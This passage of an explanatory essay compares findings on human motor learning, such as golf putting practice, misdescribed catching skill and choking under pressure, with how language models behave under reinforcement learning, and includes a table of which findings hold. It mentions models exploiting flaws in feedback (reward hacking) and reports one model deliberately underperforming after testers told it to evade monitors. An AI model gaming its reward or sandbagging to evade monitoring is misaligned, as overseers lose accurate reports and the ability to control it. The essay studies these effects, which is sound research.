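Models also get far more practice than people. Each golfer in Masters's experiment made 400 practice putts, whereas DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million solutions. If a flaw in the feedback appeared once in 10,000 attempts, a golfer would have only a 4 per cent chance of encountering it, but the model would encounter it about 530 times and could learn to exploit it. Experiments with beginners therefore provide little evidence about reward hacking.

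Coaching a person is more like giving a model a prompt or a worked example than rewarding it for approved steps, although some golfers may follow advice to please the coach. Even strong evidence that instruction is harmless would therefore not show that rewarding prescribed steps is harmless.

Finally, models have no evident counterpart to anxiety, though being watched or tested can change their behaviour. GPT-6 Astra, for example, deliberately underperformed after testers told it to evade monitors. Practising under pressure might help a golfer who chokes while trying to hole a putt, but it wouldn't fix a model that still has the skill and underperforms on purpose.

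### Which motor findings have a counterpart?

| Finding or theory about people | Proposed counterpart in models | Evidence for the match | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdescribed skill: good catchers are wrong about how they catch | A model's stated rule differs from what produces its answer | Right answers despite wrong rules (Zheng and colleagues); correct information inside the network, false statement in the text (Zhang) | Holds |
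| Practice scores can be misleading | Scores after training on examples don't reliably predict the final result | Comparisons made before and after reinforcement learning | Holds |
| Verbal overshadowing: describing something makes people worse at recognising it | Written reasoning lowers accuracy | Harm on face recognition (Liu and colleagues); none in the best models on simple picture questions (Zhang) | Partly holds |
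| Reduced exploration: learners stop looking once someone shows them a technique | Examples or step rewards narrow a model's range of methods | Repeated demonstrations limited screen-navigation agents, but step rewards kept a data-analysis agent more varied | Partly holds |
| Dependence on feedback | A model trained with frequent feedback does worse without it | Weak evidence in people; no direct test in models | Untested |
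| Reinvestment: pressure makes people apply old rules to an automatic skill | Pressure makes a model fall back on explicit steps and fail | No evident anxiety, and explicit steps often help | Fails |

The evidence for misdescribed skill is the most direct. On puzzles about an invented language, Zheng and colleagues found that models could both work out the rule and apply it in only 5.3 per cent of cases, yet 16.7 per cent of their answers after reasoning were right. Many of those right answers must have come from something other than the explicit rule. In Zhang's experiments, a simple classifier using the model's internal activity could identify which of two shapes was in front with about 90 per cent accuracy, even when the model had written the opposite.

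*Modal Aphasia* (2025) reports another case, in which a model, like the catchers, could do something it couldn't put into words. Researchers trained models to draw shapes, colours and other features from made-up names. The models drew new combinations accurately, but when asked in words what a name stood for, one of them was right only about 23 per cent of the time on shapes, its best category.

If the guidance hypothesis held for models, a model trained with feedback on every step would do worse once the feedback stopped. Uesato and colleagues' step-checked model did give worse single answers than its outcome-trained counterpart, but this is at most a hint of such an effect, because the difference was small and both models had lost the help of a reward model.

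Even if reinvestment doesn't occur in models, feedback on steps could still make them fragile. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with feedback on steps and one with feedback on answers, until they score equally well on ordinary problems. They could then reword the problems, add misleading information or limit the length of the reasoning, and see which copy loses more accuracy.
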